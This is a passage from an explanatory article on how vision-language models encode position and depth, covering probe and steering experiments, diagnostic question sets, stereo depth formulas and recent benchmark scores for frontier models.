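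The encoder's signal is also too weak in some of the cases where a model fails. Cui, Prakash and colleagues took the directions their probes had learned and added them to every image token, which strengthens the position information without indicating any particular object. On photographs, this corrected 54.5% of Qwen2-VL-2B's failures and 40.2% of Gemma's, while adding random directions corrected 13.1% and 9.6%.

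Those figures are upper limits, because the researchers chose the best strength separately for each photograph. When they chose one strength in advance and tested it on new failures, they corrected 22–38% of them, compared with 0–19% using random directions. The four test sets were small, with 21 to 41 failures each, but position information did better than random directions in all of them.

These experiments test order more than distance. The three squares are equally spaced, so a model could answer every question from their order alone. Varying the gaps while keeping the order fixed would show whether the tokens also contain usable distances.

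### Questions that content cannot answer

The last test changes the questions instead of the model. If two images contain exactly the same objects in different arrangements, and the correct answer differs, knowing what is in the image is not enough. Qi and colleagues built such a set from 500 computer-generated images with two to six coloured shapes, and asked 3,000 questions about them. LLaVA's accuracy depended on the kind of question:

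| Objects identified by | Place in the image | Place relative to another object |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 79.6% | 37.0% |
| Shape | 78.6% | 34.4% |
| Colour and shape | 70.8% | 39.4% |

A typical question of the first kind is which colour is at the bottom of the image, and a typical question of the second kind is whether the circle is below the square. One kind may be easier to guess than the other, so the gap is only suggestive. But a model with no position signal could not reach 79.6% on questions about place. LLaVA seems to represent roughly where objects are but to have trouble comparing the positions of two objects.

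Rewording a question can show whether a model fails when it encodes the image or at a later step. *Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition* (Trafton, 2025) describes TableTest, a set of images of objects arranged on a table. Small changes to a prompt could lower performance even when the two wordings were logically equivalent. In models such as LLaVA, the image encoder does not receive the question, so it produces the same tokens for both wordings. If only one wording gets the right answer, the tokens contained the necessary information and the failure happened after encoding.

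In a related result, Cui, Yang and colleagues found that most of their models' remaining errors gave the same relation whichever object the question was about. For example, the cup would be left of the plate and the plate would also be left of the cup. Better position codes might not fix this, because the problem appears to be in tracking which object the answer should describe.

Offering more than two answers also helps, because with only two, every changed answer counts as a reversal. On What'sUp, a set of photographs of the same objects in several arrangements, the options are left, right, on and under. When Cui, Yang and colleagues mirrored the encoder's positions in Qwen3-VL-4B, 91.1% of the changed answers moved to the opposite side, compared with only 3–12% under random permutations.

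None of these sets tests distance closely. A simple test is to put three markers on a blank grid and ask the model which of two is nearer to the third. Suppose the first is offset from the third by (3, 3) and the second by (5, 0). The first is nearer in a straight line, at 4.2 cells against 5, but farther in Manhattan distance, at 6 steps against 5. An axis-wise code with the 2017 frequencies and 512 dimensions also places the first marker farther away, with a code distance of 9.5 against 8.2. If a model does well when both markers are on the same axis but chooses the wrong marker in cases like this one, its position signal is probably distorted.

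The markers should appear at many positions, and some positions and distances should be kept out of training. Otherwise a model with a learned table could memorise the answers cell by cell.

### Four causes of a wrong answer

Together, the tests can separate four causes of spatial failure, which need different remedies:

| Cause | Evidence for it | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No position signal | Moving the contents only rearranges the outputs, and accuracy is at chance | Add an encoding |
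| Distorted signal | Errors depend on direction, or gather where rows end | Change the code or its frequencies |
| Signal present but unused | Probes can read positions, but the answers do not follow them | Change the training or the prompt |
| Depth missing from the image | Sizes and depths are wrong by a common factor | Add a second view, calibration or a depth sensor |

Removing the positional code easily eliminates a model's position signal, but a complete absence is rare in published models. The signal can also be missing along just one axis. When Cui, Yang and colleagues removed the horizontal code, accuracy on up-down questions changed by at most 5.6 points. Accuracy alone can be misleading, though. Without the horizontal code, Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered "left" 99.2% of the time, which gives about the same accuracy as random guessing on a balanced test.

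A model can still answer correctly when one position signal is distorted if another part of the model supplies a better one. The language model in Qwen2.5-VL encodes horizontal position with its slowest rotations, which are at most 0.000178 radians per token. Across an image 36 tokens wide, they add up to about 0.006 radians, too little to separate neighbouring columns. The 7-billion-parameter version still answers 90.1% of left-right questions correctly because its encoder also supplies horizontal position.

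Encoders can have a milder form of the same weakness. Li, Zhao and colleagues think position information in rotary encoders is indistinct. They propose strengthening it at low frequencies, which improved spatial reasoning in their tests.

In *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, Wang and Xu (2026) examined signals that models contain but don't use. They asked ten vision-language models which quarter of an image contained a named object. For each quarter, they averaged the models' internal vectors for the object's name. Adding the difference between two of these averages to the name's vector should move the answer from one quarter to the other.

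The averages already differed in early layers, but adding the difference had almost no effect there and began to change answers only in middle to deep layers. When the prompt included "Let's think step by step", the effect of adding the difference at the object's name nearly disappeared in eight of the ten models. Asking the model to describe where it saw the object restored the effect in all ten.

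Those eight models still retained the information. In InternVL3-8B, the change still raised the score of the intended answer under the step-by-step prompt, but not enough to make it the first choice. In several models, the same change worked again at the last token of the prompt in deeper layers. A position that a probe can read may therefore influence the answer at one layer or word but not at another, so a successful probe is weak evidence that a model uses distance.

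A single image does not determine depth. A camera with focal length f, measured in pixels, shows an object of width w at depth Z as fw/Z pixels wide. A toy car 18 centimetres wide at 1 metre therefore has the same width in the image as a real car 1.8 metres wide at 10 metres. No positional encoding can distinguish the two cars, because the patches have the same positions in both images.

A second camera removes the ambiguity. If two parallel cameras are a distance b apart, a point shifts by d = fb/Z pixels between their images, a shift called the disparity. The depth is then

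Z = fb/d

If the focal length f is 800 pixels and the distance b between the cameras is 10 centimetres, a disparity of 20 pixels means a depth of 4 metres, and a disparity of 10 pixels means 8 metres. The calculation requires calibration to determine f and b.

*StereoVLM* (Xu, 2026) describes a vision-language model that uses such calibrated pairs. Its 8-billion-parameter version scored 95.17% on a standard measure of depth accuracy, which counts estimates within about 25% of the true depth. Training the model to predict disparity worked much better in new environments than training it to predict depth directly. The score for reasoning about whole objects was lower, at 66.98, so accurate depth does not guarantee good spatial reasoning.

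A model can still estimate depth from one image when it recognises objects of familiar size. *Unlocking Dense Metric Depth Estimation in VLMs* (2026) found that even vision-language models with extra spatial training did worse than guessing the same depth everywhere. The paper's own model, trained to predict depth across the image, beat most specialist vision models. *VLM3* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that ordinary vision-language models can learn 3D tasks if the training data are large and varied and focal lengths are made uniform. Fixing the focal length removes one unknown, but the size of an unfamiliar object is still unknown. *What the Averages Hide* (2026) reports that single-image depth models still fail in everyday scenes, mostly because they get the scale wrong.

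Models also use position in the flat image as a clue to depth, because things higher in a photograph are often farther away. Cui, Yang and colleagues found that in Qwen2.5-VL-7B this depended on an intact code for height in the image, but the result did not hold on a second benchmark. *CueClash* (2026) finds that frontier models also judge 3D relations largely by position in the flat image. When that position is misleading, an accurate code for it can contribute to a wrong answer.

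### How well frontier models do

Frontier models now do well on several spatial tasks that earlier models failed. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, a model draws an apartment's floor plan from about 20 photographs. Scores run from 0 for a random plan to 1 for a perfect one. Gemini 4 Carbon scores 0.586, the same as humans, followed by Gemini 4 Argon at 0.544, Claude Opus 5.5 at 0.512 and GPT-6 Astra at 0.497. GPT-5.5, one of the best models when the benchmark appeared in May 2026, scores 0.362.

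The tie with humans is approximate, because people drew plans for only 12 of the 50 apartments. The benchmark also measures little about distance. Half of the score depends on which rooms connect to each other, and most of the rest depends on the numbers of rooms and doors, so a plan with the right rooms and doors could score highly even if every wall had the wrong length.

Other results support the same conclusion. Rao's *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon scored 87% on ERQA, a test of physical and spatial problems in 3D environments. Using figures from the research group Epoch AI, gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra finds about 80% of assembly mistakes in photographs of IKEA furniture. The best model in November 2025 found 28%.

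The Chinese technology site Leiphone reported in November 2026, in *VLM 在预测性空间推理上的缺口还有多大？*, that the best of 21 models scored only 58.0% on a test of predictive spatial reasoning.

The rise from 28% to 80% took ten months. Self-attention without position information was permutation-equivariant the whole time, so that symmetry can explain the earlier models' 28% only if they lacked a working position signal. Poor spatial answers are not enough to establish that they did. In most of the open models where researchers edited the position signal directly, it was present and affected the answers, and many of the remaining errors arose in processing after the encoder.
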